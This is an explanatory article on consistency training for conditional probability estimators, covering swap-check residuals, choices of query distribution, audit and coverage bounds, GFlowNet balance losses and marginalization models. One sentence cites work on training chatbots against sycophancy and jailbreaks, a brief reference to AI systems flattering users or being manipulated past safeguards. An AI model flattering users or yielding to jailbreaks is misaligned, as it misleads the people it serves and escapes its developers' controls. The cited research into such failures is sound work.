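# Choosing which conditional queries to penalize during consistency training

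## Consistency penalties and the need to choose queries

A conditional estimator is a neural network that answers many different queries. A query is a request for the probability of some variables given the values of others, or given nothing at all. Strauss and Oliva (2021), in *Arbitrary Conditional Distributions with Energy*, use the example of a doctor whose patients arrive with different tests already done, so both the known facts and the illnesses in question vary from patient to patient. A single conditional estimator replaces the exponentially many models that would be needed to cover every combination separately.

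The textbook way to answer such queries is to learn a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every complete combination of values, and then add up the probabilities of the combinations that match. The addition takes the most computation. With twenty yes-or-no variables, the probability that five of them take particular values is a sum of 32,768 terms, and each additional variable doubles that number. A conditional estimator avoids the sum by predicting variables directly. Training hides a random part of each data record, and the network learns to predict each hidden variable from the visible ones. A query's mask is the subset of variables whose values appear in it. To answer a query about several variables at once, the user multiplies one-variable answers using the product rule.

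When a network learns its answers separately, they can conflict in ways that answers from one joint distribution cannot. An estimator is coherent if all of its answers could come from a single joint distribution. Consistency training tries to restore coherence by adding a penalty to the training loss whenever related answers conflict. There are far too many combinations of answers to check them all, so consistency training requires choosing which ones to penalize.

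"Consistency training" is also the name of a method for fast sampling from diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise in steps). *Stabilizing Physics-Informed Consistency Models via Structure-Preserving Training* (2026) describes how the method trains a network to map every point on a denoising path to the same endpoint. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use the name in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* for teaching a chatbot to answer the same way when someone rephrases a prompt or adds irrelevant cues.

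### A contradiction between two variables

Suppose an estimator Q gives these four answers about two events, A and B:

- Q(A) = 0.5
- Q(B given A) = 0.8
- Q(B) = 0.5
- Q(A given B) = 0.6

The product rule gives two different values for the probability that A and B both happen. Computed as P(A)P(B | A), it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, but computed as P(B)P(A | B), it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. No joint distribution is consistent with all four of these probabilities.

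A check is an identity of probability theory that ties several queries together, and the one that fails here is the swap check: adding variable i and then j must give the same probability as adding j and then i. The residual is the amount by which the answers miss, usually as a difference of log probabilities. Here it is ln 0.40 − ln 0.30 = ln(4/3), or about 0.288. In general there may be other variables, S, with known values. Write Q(i | S) for the estimator's probability that variable i takes its value given the values in S. The residual of the swap check is then

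r = ln Q(i | S) + ln Q(j | S, i) − ln Q(j | S) − ln Q(i | S, j).

Each of the four answers is coherent alone, since any number between 0 and 1 is the right answer to a query under some joint distribution. In this example, any three of the answers are also consistent with each other, and the contradiction appears only when all four are taken together. Similarly, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many language model failures are invisible to anyone who grades one response at a time. "Choosing which queries to penalize" is therefore shorthand, because the penalty applies to a check, which always involves several queries.

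A network trained on good data can still make contradictory predictions, partly because it estimates more numbers than a joint distribution needs. A joint distribution over two yes-or-no variables has three free numbers, but a conditional estimator supplies six: a probability for A with B unknown, true and false, and the same for B. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) traces contradictions in word-prediction models to this surplus. The other reason is that the ordinary data loss scores each prediction separately, without comparing it to the others. Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, a study of language models that fill in hidden words in any order, notes that flexible networks with such a loss typically have no architectural reason to satisfy the identities exactly. A network that matched every true conditional would pass every consistency check, but finite networks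 trained on finite data fall short of that.

Strauss and Oliva measured this inconsistency on HEPMASS, a particle-physics dataset with 21 variables. They computed the same log-likelihoods under 1,000 random orderings of the variables and found an average standard deviation of 0.878, so a typical ordering differed from the average by a factor of more than two in probability. Large language models are also inconsistent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked them for the probabilities of events built from stock returns, then computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the answers. They found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold. This matters for safety proposals that rely on trustworthy probabilities, such as the Scientist AI Predictor that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026)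 describe in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

### The loss, and the three choices inside it

Consistency training minimizes a sum of two terms:

Loss(θ) = DataLoss(θ) + λ · E[ r(c; θ)² ], with c drawn from q.

θ stands for the network's weights, c for a check and r(c; θ) for the check's residual. The data loss is typically the average negative log probability that the network gives to the hidden values in real records. The second term is the consistency penalty, scaled by the penalty weight λ. Training draws its checks from the query distribution q. In practice, each training step samples a few checks and averages their squared residuals.

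Pres and colleagues give the same structure for every kind of consistency condition. Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) give a worked example from statistics in *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference*. Bayes' theorem implies that prior times likelihood, divided by posterior, is the same for every setting of a model's parameters. They sample several settings, compute the logarithm of that ratio for each, and add λ times the variance of these logarithms to the data loss.

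Selecting checks means choosing q, which combines three decisions: the variables, their values and the identity to check. The choice of variables covers which pair to swap and which others to treat as known. The values matter because checks on "smoker, aged 60" and "smoker, aged 6" involve the same variables but have separate residuals, so the estimator may pass one and fail the other. The identity can be a swap check or the sum rule, by which the probability of A must equal the probability of A with B plus that of A without B. It can also be the product rule applied to a network that gives joint probabilities directly, as in *Generative Marginalization Models* (Liu, Ramadge and Adams, 2024).

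If q gives a check zero probability, that check never directly affects the weights. One of the main points of disagreement between methods is whether q should resemble the deployment distribution, which is the distribution of queries the estimator will receive in use.

### Why the data loss has to stay

Coherence concerns only how the answers fit one another, so an estimator can be coherent and still useless to the doctor. For example, an estimator that gives every yes-or-no variable a probability of 0.5, whatever the known values, passes every coherence check because its answers match a set of independent fair coins.

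Real networks do reach this kind of degenerate solution. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) first trained a model only to give matching answers to paraphrases of the same question about a medical image. The model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, which made it almost perfectly consistent but reduced its accuracy to chance. Agreement across paraphrases is a simpler condition than a probability identity, but probability penalties have produced the same result. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained language models against an adversary that bets on contradictions among their probabilities. Contradictions between a claim and its negation fell by two orders of magnitude, but half of the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. With an added term that rewarded calibration, the method met every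 preregistered criterion without losing task accuracy.

A data loss prevents total collapse, but the penalty can still make correct answers worse. If, in the example above, the true probability of A and B together is 0.40 and A and B each have probability 0.5, then three of the estimator's four answers are exactly right. The only error is Q(A given B), which is 0.6 but should be 0.8. The penalty doesn't depend on which answer is wrong. Its gradient has the same size for all four log probabilities, so it lowers Q(A) and Q(B given A) and raises the other two. If the four could move freely and no other loss acted on them, the two estimates of the joint probability would meet at √(0.40 × 0.30) ≈ 0.346. The residual would then be zero, but Q(A given B) would have risen only to about 0.645, and the three correct answers would now be wrong.

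Dragonevskiy, extending an older result, proves that for any incoherent set of unconditional probabilities, the nearest coherent set has a lower squared error however the facts turn out. Making answers coherent therefore need not reduce accuracy. But a squared-residual penalty on a network of limited size may lead to a different set of answers from the nearest coherent one, and Strauss and Oliva's experiment suggests that it sometimes does. They continued training already trained estimators with an extra loss term, the variance of the answer across ten orderings, at several weights.

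| Dataset | Weight of the extra term | Average log-likelihood (higher is better) | Standard deviation across orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER (6 variables) | 0 | 0.622 | 0.072 |
| POWER | 2 | 0.619 | 0.051 |
| HEPMASS (21 variables) | 0 | −3.555 | 0.878 |
| HEPMASS | 2 | −4.090 | 0.505 |

The extra coherence barely reduced log-likelihood on POWER but reduced it by half a unit on HEPMASS, which is a large loss for making answers agree with each other.

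If two routes to the same probability disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so a large residual (the gap between the two results) proves error even when nobody knows the truth. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) measured residuals and errors for seven current language models on problems with known answers. The residuals compared each model's direct probability for an event with the one implied by its judgments about a hidden cause. Within each model, larger residuals went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. A small residual is much weaker evidence of accuracy. The most coherent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average residual of 0.08 in log-odds but an average error of 0.34.

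### Why swap checks are enough

Swap checks are the only kind of identity needed to establish coherence if an estimator's one-variable conditionals are positive and normalized (for each query, the probabilities of the possible values sum to one). Under those conditions, an estimator that passes every swap check is coherent. The proof has three steps.

1. Pick a complete assignment of values and an order of the variables, and multiply the one-variable answers along that order. Exchanging two neighbours in the order changes only two factors, and the swap check guarantees that their product stays the same. A series of neighbour exchanges can turn any order into any other, just as one can sort a hand of cards. So every order gives the assignment the same number, P.
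2. These numbers sum to one. To see this, sum over the last variable in the order: its factor adds up to one and drops out. Then do the same for the variable before it, and so on down to the first. P is therefore a genuine joint distribution.
3. Each of the estimator's answers is a conditional probability of P. For the query Q(i | S), choose an order that begins with the variables in S and continues with i, and sum out everything later. What remains is P(S, i) = P(S) · Q(i | S). Since P(S) is positive, dividing by it gives Q(i | S) = P(i | S).

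Kim proves the first step and its converse, which is that an estimator must pass every swap check if all its orders agree. Normalization is rarely a problem because a network's usual output layer enforces it. The result covers queries about several variables as long as the user computes their answers from one-variable answers. A network with a separate output for joint probabilities also needs product-rule checks.

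Kim's proof also shows that small residuals can add up, because the log gap between two orders is exactly the sum of the residuals along the exchanges that connect them. Reversing an order of 20 variables takes 190 exchanges. If each had a residual of 0.01 with the same sign, the two orders would differ by 1.9 in log probability, a factor of about 6.7. Residuals of mixed sign would partly cancel.

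### How many checks there are

Running every swap check is hard because the number of checks grows exponentially with the number of variables, N. A one-variable conditional predicts one variable, and each of the other N − 1 is either known or unknown, so there are N·2^(N−1) conditionals. *Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2022) gives the same count. A swap check involves a pair of variables, and each of the remaining N − 2 is either known or unknown, so there are N(N−1)/2 · 2^(N−2) checks for each complete assignment of values. For N = 3, the structure is a cube with the 8 subsets of variables at its corners, the 12 conditionals along its edges and the 6 swap checks as its faces.

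| Variables (N) | One-variable conditionals | Swap checks for each assignment of values | Distinct swap checks over all assignments, yes-or-no variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 36 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 11,520 | about 1.2 million |
| 20 | about 10.5 million | about 49.8 million | about 294 billion |

The last column is smaller than the third column times the number of assignments, because assignments that differ only in variables outside a check share that check. Some checks are also redundant. On the cube, if any five faces pass, the sixth must pass too. Removing all such redundancy for N = 20 would still leave about 9.4 million checks for each assignment.

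Strauss and Oliva's longest training run had 1.6 million steps of 512 records each. One swap check per record in a run of that length would include at most 0.28% of the distinct checks on only twenty yes-or-no variables. Coverage, the share of possible or expected queries on which training gives reason to expect small residuals, could still be much higher, because the same weights produce every answer and a correction to one may carry over to others.

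## What checking a sample of queries shows about the rest

Probability theory settles some of what a sample of checks implies about the rest. The remainder depends on how the network generalizes.

### If every check can come up

Suppose the query distribution q gives every check a positive probability. The expected penalty is the sum of q(c) · r(c)² over all checks c, and no term can be negative. If the sum is zero, every term is zero, and because q(c) is positive, every residual r(c) is zero. The estimator then passes every swap check and is coherent. Liu and colleagues likewise state their product-rule condition for every ordering of the variables, every assignment of values and every step along the ordering. They also prove that, in the ideal case, imposing the condition doesn't change the best solution, because the joint distribution that best fits the data already satisfies it.

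This argument is no basis for choosing one q over another, because a uniform q and a q that picks some checks a billion times more often than others have exactly the same perfect solutions. It also applies only when the penalty is exactly zero, and real runs stop at a small positive number. For example, 20 yes-or-no variables have 294 billion distinct swap checks. If these are sampled uniformly, an expected penalty of 0.0001 could mean a residual of 0.01 on every check, which is harmless for most purposes. It could also mean that the network fails only one check in a million, or about 294,000 checks, but misses each of those by 10 log units, a factor of about 22,000.

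Most of the theory about small nonzero penalties comes from research on generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet builds an object, such as a molecule, piece by piece and is meant to produce each object with probability proportional to a given reward. Its training loss, called a balance loss, is the squared log ratio of two calculations of the same quantity, one working forward from a partial object and the other backward from a more complete one. If the partial objects are partial assignments of values, this loss closely resembles a squared product-rule residual. *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual balance losses guarantee correct sampling only when they are zero everywhere, so GFlowNets have the same problem.

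### When training and use draw different checks

Let p be the distribution of checks that matter in use: pick a query from the deployment distribution, then pick a check that contains it. The penalty in use is

E_p[r²] = Σ p(c) r(c)² = Σ q(c) · [p(c)/q(c)] · r(c)² ≤ R · E_q[r²],

where R is the largest value of p(c)/q(c) over all checks. The second step multiplies and divides by q(c), and the third replaces every ratio with the largest one. If some check occurs in use but never in training, R is infinite and the bound is empty.

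For example, suppose a class of queries makes up 10% of use but only 0.1% of training, with the same relative frequencies inside the class. Then R = 0.10/0.001 = 100. If the training penalty is 0.0001 and all the error lies inside this class, the mean squared residual there is 0.0001/0.001 = 0.1, so a typical residual is about 0.32, a factor of 1.37. Since a tenth of use falls in the class, the penalty in use is 0.01, which is 100 times the training penalty. If the error is instead spread evenly over all checks, the penalty in use is still 0.0001, and the bound is 100 times higher than the actual penalty. The training penalty alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. For a user who asks only queries from this class, R is 1,000.

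Raising the class to 1% of the training checks would cut R to 10. More generally, a designer who knows p can keep R at or below 1/α by drawing a fraction α of the training checks from p, whatever the other checks are. With half the checks from p, the penalty in use is at most twice the training penalty.

*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen et al., 2026) uses the same change of distribution to relate a GFlowNet's loss to the accuracy of its samples. It measures error by the symmetric KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For losses that compare complete construction paths, this error is at most 2√(R · E[h²]), where h is the log ratio on a path. R compares the training distribution with a "discrepancy distribution", which concentrates on the paths that the model takes too often or too rarely. If the mean squared log ratio is 0.0001,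 the bound is 0.02 when R is 1 and 0.2 when R is 100. Nobody can compute the discrepancy distribution in practice, because it depends on the target that the model is still learning, so the theorem describes a good training distribution without providing a way to find one.

### Auditing a finished network

An audit avoids the question of what training did. Fix a trained network and a tolerance, say a residual of 0.01, and call a check clean if its residual is within the tolerance. Let v be the unknown share of violating checks under the distribution that the auditor samples from. The probability that m independent draws are all clean is (1 − v)^m, which is at most e^(−vm). If v were ln(1/δ)/m or more, this probability would be at most δ. After m clean draws, the auditor can therefore conclude with confidence 1 − δ that

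v < ln(1/δ)/m.

If 3,000 checks find no violations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is ln(20)/3,000, or about 0.1%. One violation among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

The total number of checks does not appear in the formula, so 3,000 draws are as informative about 294 billion checks as about ten million. But 0.1% of 294 billion is 294 million possible violations, and the audit puts no upper bound on their size. If the network never gives a probability below one in a million, no swap residual can exceed 27.6. Even then, the audit shows only that the mean squared residual is at most about 0.76, far above the 0.0001 that a designer might hope for.

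Rare queries are a more serious gap. A class that makes up one query in 100,000 has only about a 3% chance of appearing among 3,000 draws, so a network could get the whole class wrong and usually pass. For a doctor, that class might be the combination of test results that points to a rare and fatal disease. Auditing the class separately, with 3,000 draws from it, solves this problem, but only for classes that someone has thought to name.

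Lei and colleagues prove a version of the audit bound for GFlowNets. The auditor draws m paths that end in objects from the true target distribution, and n paths from the model. If every path has a log ratio within c, then with confidence 1 − 2α the total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event) is at most

e^(2c) − 1 + ln(1/α)/m + ln(1/α)/n.

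With 3,000 paths of each kind, c = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the limit is about 0.023. Samples from the true target are hard to get, since producing them is the reason for training a GFlowNet. Lei and colleagues' practical version draws from a stored set of high-reward objects that the model has already found, so its guarantee covers only that set.

### Why training checks do not count as an audit

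The calculation with (1 − v)^m assumes that the network was fixed before the auditor drew the checks. If the network trained on those same checks, passing them is weak evidence. A network that had memorized 3,000 checks would pass all of them, even if it failed nearly everything else. Repeated audits can cause the same problem more slowly. If an engineer retrains the network until it passes a fixed set of checks, that set has become training data, so each new audit needs newly drawn checks.

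Training checks can still support a guarantee, but the guarantee has to hold for every network that training might have produced. If there are H possible networks, the probability that any network with a violating share of v or more passes all m checks is at most H · e^(−vm). The limit on v therefore rises to (ln H + ln(1/δ))/m. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so ln H is about 11 million. Reaching a limit of 0.1% would take about 11 billion clean checks instead of 3,000.

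Operations researchers met this problem earlier, in large linear programs. De Farias and Van Roy (2004), in *On Constraint Sampling in the Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, studied planning problems in which every combination of a situation and an action adds one linear constraint. Their programs have only K adjustable numbers but far too many constraints to list. They sample m constraints, impose those and ignore the rest. If

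m ≥ (4/ε) · (K ln(12/ε) + ln(2/δ)),

then with confidence 1 − δ, every solution that satisfies the sampled constraints violates at most a share ε of all constraints, weighted by the sampling distribution. The total number of constraints again drops out. For K = 10, a share of 0.1% and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 390,000 samples. That is 130 times as many as the audit needs, because the guarantee has to cover the solution that the optimizer chose in response to those very samples.

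De Farias and Van Roy explain the result geometrically, treating each constraint as a direction in a space with about K dimensions. After enough draws, the sampled directions cover that space, so any constraint that was left out lies close to one that was included. Consistency training relies on the hope of similar coverage, but the theorem does not carry over directly, because a network's residuals are not linear in its weights and a penalty only makes violations smaller, whereas a linear program enforces its sampled constraints exactly. The formula would also require about 38 billion samples at K = 1,000,000. Networks often generalize much better than such worst-case formulas suggest, but whether they do so here has to be shown by experiments.

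Two of De Farias and Van Roy's other findings bear on the choice of checks. First, a small share of violations can matter a great deal, because dropping a single constraint from a general linear program can move the best solution arbitrarily far. They rule this out for planning problems by using the special structure of those problems. Second, their guarantee on solution quality requires sampling from a distribution that depends on the optimal plan, which is unknown. They call this a "major weakness". If the designer samples from a different distribution, the required number of samples grows roughly in proportion to a constant C. This constant plays the same role as R and limits how much worse the violations can be under the ideal distribution than under the one used.

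### From single checks to whole orderings

Small residuals add up between orderings, but the gap of 1.9 log units for 20 variables requires all 190 residuals of 0.01 to have the same sign. If the signs were random and independent, the typical gap would be 0.01 × √190, or about 0.14, which is a factor of only 1.15 in probability. A squared penalty discards the signs, so a low value is compatible with either case. There is also no general reason to expect random signs. For example, a network trained mostly on one ordering might favour that ordering at every swap.

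The audit is also weaker for long routes between orderings, because the chance of a violation accumulates with each swap. Suppose 3,000 clean checks have put the violating share below 0.1%, and that each swap on a randomly chosen route follows the audited distribution. The probability that a route of 190 swaps contains at least one violation could then be as high as 190 × 0.1%, or 19%. Getting this below 1% would take about 57,000 clean checks. Auditing orderings directly takes fewer queries. Each check draws two orderings and a complete assignment of values, then compares the two joint probabilities, which requires 40 one-variable answers. After 3,000 clean comparisons, the share of disagreeing pairs is limited to 0.1%.

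Lei and colleagues find a similar difference between losses on single steps and losses on whole paths. If every complete path has a log ratio within c, the total variation distance from the target is at most 1 − e^(−2c). If only the single steps meet that limit, the bound is 1 − e^(−2Lc), where L is the longest path length. With c = 0.01 and L = 20, the bounds are about 0.02 and 0.33. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (Yu, 2025) gives a more pessimistic bound, which lets the squared error on a path grow exponentially with its length. The proof applies a loose inequality at every step, so actual errors may grow much more slowly.

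Residuals of the same size can also do different amounts of harm, depending on where they occur. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) starts with a perfectly balanced GFlowNet and adds extra probability flow to one branch. The resulting error depends on how much flow is affected and how much of the target lies below that branch. On a regular tree, an imbalance near the root can do more harm than one near the leaves. Similarly, in a conditional estimator for 20 yes-or-no variables, an error in Q(i) with nothing known affects the probability of all 1,048,576 complete assignments, while an error in Q(i | S) with the other 19 values known affects only two.

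Da Silva and colleagues put less weight on steps near the root, even though residuals there can do more harm. They weighted each step inversely to the number of final objects reachable from it, so that no group of steps would dominate the loss. Compared with equal weights, this sped up convergence on two of their four benchmarks and made little difference on the other two. The harm a residual can do is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to how much weight it should get in training.

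A residual can be large even when the overall distribution is almost unchanged. Lei and colleagues describe a tree whose leaves all have reward 1 except one, which has a tiny reward. A trained model has learned this correctly, and then the reward of that leaf rises to 1. On a binary tree of depth 20, the model's total variation error is then about one in a million. If the old reward was also one in a million, the squared log ratio at that leaf is about 191. Someone drawing random samples would hardly notice the error, even though a query about that leaf would return an answer wrong by a factor of a million. Users of a conditional estimator can ask about any combination, so a guarantee on the overall distribution may not protect them.

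### How many training samples are enough

Yu derives a sample count that depends directly on the match between distributions. Let D be the largest ratio between the target probability of a path and its probability in training. The number of samples needed for accuracy ε with confidence 1 − δ then grows in proportion to

D · ln(1/δ)/ε².

If D is 100, training seems to need about 100 times as many samples as it would with a perfect match. But the proof only bounds the error in an estimate of the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the weights), where each sample counts in proportion to its own probability ratio. It does not bound the error of the network at the end of training. Yu also analyses a squared error in the plain ratio, while most GFlowNet software uses the squared log ratio. The result is best read as an account of how mismatch makes the training signal noisier.

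Another of Yu's bounds does concern the accuracy of the learned distribution. It requires a number of samples proportional to |S| · L · ln(|S|/δ)/ε², where |S| is the number of partial objects. Twenty yes-or-no variables have 3^20 partial assignments, or about 3.5 billion. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is roughly 170 trillion samples, before any constant factor. Strauss and Oliva's longest run used about 0.8 billion records. The bound is so large because it requires training to visit every partial object and does not account for what a network infers about one from another.

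Hu and colleagues show that, with a fixed training distribution and a suitable step size, the expected loss after T training steps is at most a constant divided by T, plus a floor. The error in the sampled distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving the part above the floor takes four times as many steps. The floor reflects imbalance that no small change to the weights can remove. It is zero for a lookup table with a separate entry for every quantity, but its size for a neural network is unknown. The result on sampling error also assumes that the coverage ratio R stays bounded throughout training. If the training distribution changes along with the model, as it does when a method keeps moving its checks to wherever the network is currently worst, the same rates hold only while those changes stay small relative to the progress each step makes.

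The audit bound requires no assumption about generalization, because the audit tests the finished network on fresh draws. The full-support argument and the change-of-distribution bound require none either, but they take the expected penalty over all of q as given, and a training log shows only the average over the checks sampled so far. Inferring the expected penalty from that average does require an assumption about generalization, and Hu and colleagues warn that good coverage alone does not justify treating the two as the same.

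*On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks* (Krichel, Malkin and colleagues, 2024) bounds this gap for samples drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The expected loss is at most the training average, plus a term for how flexible the network is, plus M√(ln(1/η)/(2n)), where M is the largest possible loss, n is the number of samples and 1 − η is the confidence. If M is 100, which allows log ratios of up to 10, then with a million samples and 95% confidence the last term is 0.12, more than a thousand times a training penalty of 0.0001. Krichel and colleagues also call this sampling assumption unrealistic, since GFlowNets usually train on paths drawn from their own changing policy. Their alternative bound drops the assumption but depends on the fourth root of the loss. If the average loss on the model's own paths is 0.0001 and M is again 100, the average loss on the target's paths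 could still be about 7.

For masks that never occur in training, R is infinite and neither of these bounds applies. An estimator's answers there depend entirely on how the network extrapolates. Hu and colleagues point out that some changes to the weights may alter the results elsewhere without affecting any training item, so even a perfect training loss would not determine those answers. Krichel and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation on a small two-dimensional grid with nine high-reward regions. They hid randomly chosen grid points by excluding every path through them from the loss, then measured how well the network reconstructed the full distribution. Networks trained with a loss on single steps did slightly better on the hidden points than networks trained with a loss on whole paths, even though step-level checks have the weaker worst-case guarantee.

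## Uniform sampling over variable subsets

The simplest policy for choosing masks is to exclude none and sample uniformly, but the sampling can be uniform over masks, mask sizes or orderings of the variables. With many variables, which one is used determines whether some ordinary kinds of query get any training.

### Uniform over masks, sizes or orderings

The most literal version gives every subset of variables the same probability. A designer can draw such a mask by tossing a fair coin for each variable and revealing its value on heads. *Arbitrarily-Conditioned Multi-Functional Diffusion for Multi-Physics Emulation* (2024) calls a masking probability of 0.5 a "natural choice" for designers without prior knowledge, since it makes the masks as varied as possible.

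But the number of heads in a long series of tosses is rarely far from half. For N = 100, the mask contains 30 or fewer variables only about 4 times in 100,000. A run of 0.8 billion records, the size of Strauss and Oliva's run on the POWER dataset, would include about 32,000 such masks. It would have about a 37% chance of including even one mask of 20 or fewer variables. If a doctor knows only five of the hundred facts about a patient that the network covers, training almost certainly never included that kind of query.

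Drawing the size first avoids this. Strauss and Oliva pick the number of known variables from 0 to N − 1 with equal probability, then pick a random subset of that size. *Masking schemes for universal marginalisers* (Gautam, Lomeli and colleagues, 2020) calls this "uniform sizewise" sampling and the coin-toss version "uniform power setwise".

Two other recipes sound different but give essentially the same masks as size-first sampling:

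- Draw a hiding rate u uniformly between 0 and 1, then hide each variable independently with probability u. Averaged over u, every mask size from 0 to N has the same probability, 1/(N + 1).
- Shuffle the variables, draw a step d uniformly from 1 to N, treat the first d − 1 variables as known and predict the next one. Every size from 0 to N − 1 is then equally likely, and the shuffle makes all subsets of that size equally likely.

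| For N = 100 | Chance of 30 or fewer known variables | Chance of one particular mask of 5 | Chance of one particular mask of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over masks | 0.004% | 1 in 1.3 × 10^30 | 1 in 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Uniform over sizes, then masks | 31% | 1 in 7.5 billion | 1 in 1.0 × 10^31 |

The coverage ratio R bounds how much larger the penalty can be in use than in training. Considering masks alone, if a user's queries have five known variables chosen at random, R is 100 under size-first sampling and about 1.7 × 10^22 under coin tosses. If the user always knows the same 50 variables, R is about eight times smaller under coin tosses, but it is so large under both schemes that the bound is useless.

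Even when mask sizes are chosen uniformly, the loss can also give them unequal weight. Strauss and Oliva sum the data loss over all hidden variables, so with 100 variables, the empty mask contributes 100 terms and a mask with 99 observed variables contributes one. *Amortized conditional inference under changing parameter information in small-angle X-ray scattering* (2026) draws masks in the same way but divides the loss by the number of hidden variables, which removes this effect.

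### Marginalization models

Liu and colleagues apply uniform orderings to a consistency penalty. Their marginalization models consist of two networks. The marginal network takes a partial assignment, with a special symbol in place of each unknown value, and returns the log probability of the known values in a single pass. Write M(S) for that probability. The conditional network supplies Q(i | S), the probability of one more variable's value. By the product rule, M(S) · Q(i | S) should equal M(S, i), so the residual is

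r = ln M(S) + ln Q(i | S) − ln M(S, i).

Sampling and penalizing a check takes four steps:

1. Draw a complete assignment of values, such as an image from the training set.
2. Shuffle the variables, with every ordering equally likely.
3. Draw a step d uniformly from 1 to N. The first d − 1 variables form S, and the next one is i.
4. Compute the three log probabilities at the values drawn and adjust the weights to reduce r².

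For example, if M(S) = 0.2, Q(i | S) = 0.5 and M(S, i) = 0.12, then r = ln 0.10 − ln 0.12 = −0.18, and the check adds 0.033 to the penalty.

Liu and colleagues ultimately want the model to satisfy the sum rule, which requires M(S) to equal the sum of M(S, i) over all values of i. Checking this directly takes one network evaluation for each value, plus one for M(S), so a colour value in an image, which has 256 levels, would need 257 evaluations. With the conditional network, the sum rule can be split into 256 product-rule checks, one for each value, which need only three evaluations each. If all 256 pass, the sum rule follows, because adding them up gives M(S) times the sum of the conditional probabilities, which is one. Training can therefore sample a single value at a time.

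Splitting the rule multiplies the number of checks, but random sampling doesn't require listing them. A CIFAR-10 image is a 32-by-32 colour photograph with 3,072 colour values, and the number of distinct one-value checks on such images has more than 7,400 digits. Liu and colleagues trained the marginal network for 25 passes through 50,000 images. One check per image in each pass makes 1.25 million checks, so almost all of the network's accuracy on new images must come from generalization.

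When training from data, Liu and colleagues fit the conditional network first, then hold it fixed while training the marginal network to match it. The penalty therefore can't correct contradictions among the conditional network's own outputs. For a set S and two more variables, i and j, two product-rule checks connect S to S ∪ {i, j} through i, and two more connect them through j. Adding the residuals on one route and subtracting those on the other cancels every marginal term M and leaves the conditional network's swap residual. If that residual is 0.288, as in the example with events A and B, at least one of the four product-rule residuals must have a magnitude of 0.072 or more, whatever the marginal network outputs.

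### Fit, speed and remaining inconsistency

Liu and colleagues compared their model with an any-order model, which has only a conditional network and must multiply that network's outputs one variable at a time. ImageNet32 contains small colour photographs of many more kinds of object than CIFAR-10. Text8 contains 250-character pieces of Wikipedia.

| Dataset | Bits per colour value or character, both models | Correlation: marginalization model | Correlation: any-order model | Seconds: marginalization model | Seconds: any-order model |
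|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.495 | 2,401 |
| ImageNet32 | 3.60 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.243 | 4,995 |
| Text8 | 1.48 | 0.945 | 0.987 | 0.005 | 41.40 |

The strongest result is the marginal network's speed. It was about 4,000 to 8,300 times faster because it replaces hundreds or thousands of passes with one.

The identical fit scores are weak evidence that enforcing consistency doesn't worsen fit, because Liu and colleagues computed them with the conditional network, which the penalty did not affect. Learning to answer in any order does worsen fit. On Text8, a standard left-to-right language model needs 1.35 bits per character, while both any-order methods need 1.48.

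The correlations measure how well each model's log probabilities track those of the best-fitting model. For the any-order model, they compare two random orderings of the same network. On Text8, the marginal network tracks that reference noticeably less well than a second ordering does. Correlation is also unaffected by any error that shifts all log probabilities by the same amount. Liu and colleagues removed test examples whose log probabilities were too similar, using a threshold of 10 on these three datasets, so errors of one or two units would barely affect the result.

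The residual is a more direct measure of coherence. On CIFAR-10, it averaged about 0.3 log units. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether this is the average size of r or the average of r², which is their definition of consistency error. A typical check is off by a factor of 1.35 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second. Their appendix gives the same residual for ImageNet32, but it also repeats CIFAR-10's score for fit, so the residual may also be a copying error.

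A residual of 0.3 is compatible with a correlation of 0.98 because whole images have such low probabilities. At 2.88 bits per colour value, the log probability of a CIFAR-10 image is about −6,100. The gap in log probability between the marginal network's estimate for an image and the product of the conditional estimates is the sum of 3,072 residuals. If each were 0.3 with a random sign, the typical gap would be about 17 log units. This might not change which of two images gets the higher probability, but it is a factor of more than 10 million in the probability itself. The correlation therefore overstates the model's accuracy for uses that need the actual probability.

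Liu and colleagues also trained models without data, using a formula that scores each configuration. In this setting, the penalty trains both networks together. On a 10-by-10 grid of interacting magnetic spins, the marginalization model needed 0.80 bits per spin, compared with 0.79 for a model with one fixed ordering and 1.00 for random guessing. It computed probabilities about 1,400 times faster than the fixed-order model. On a 30-by-30 grid, the marginalization model reached 0.83 bits per spin, while the fixed-order model ran out of memory.

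### Which values to use

The marginalization procedure samples only the ordering and the step uniformly. It draws the values from a separate distribution that the designer must choose.

In a short appendix, Liu and colleagues describe trying values from the data, values generated by the model, random values and mixtures on a toy problem, a checkerboard pattern encoded in 32 bits. They report that all worked fairly well, which they attribute to the problem being easy, but they don't give scores for each choice.

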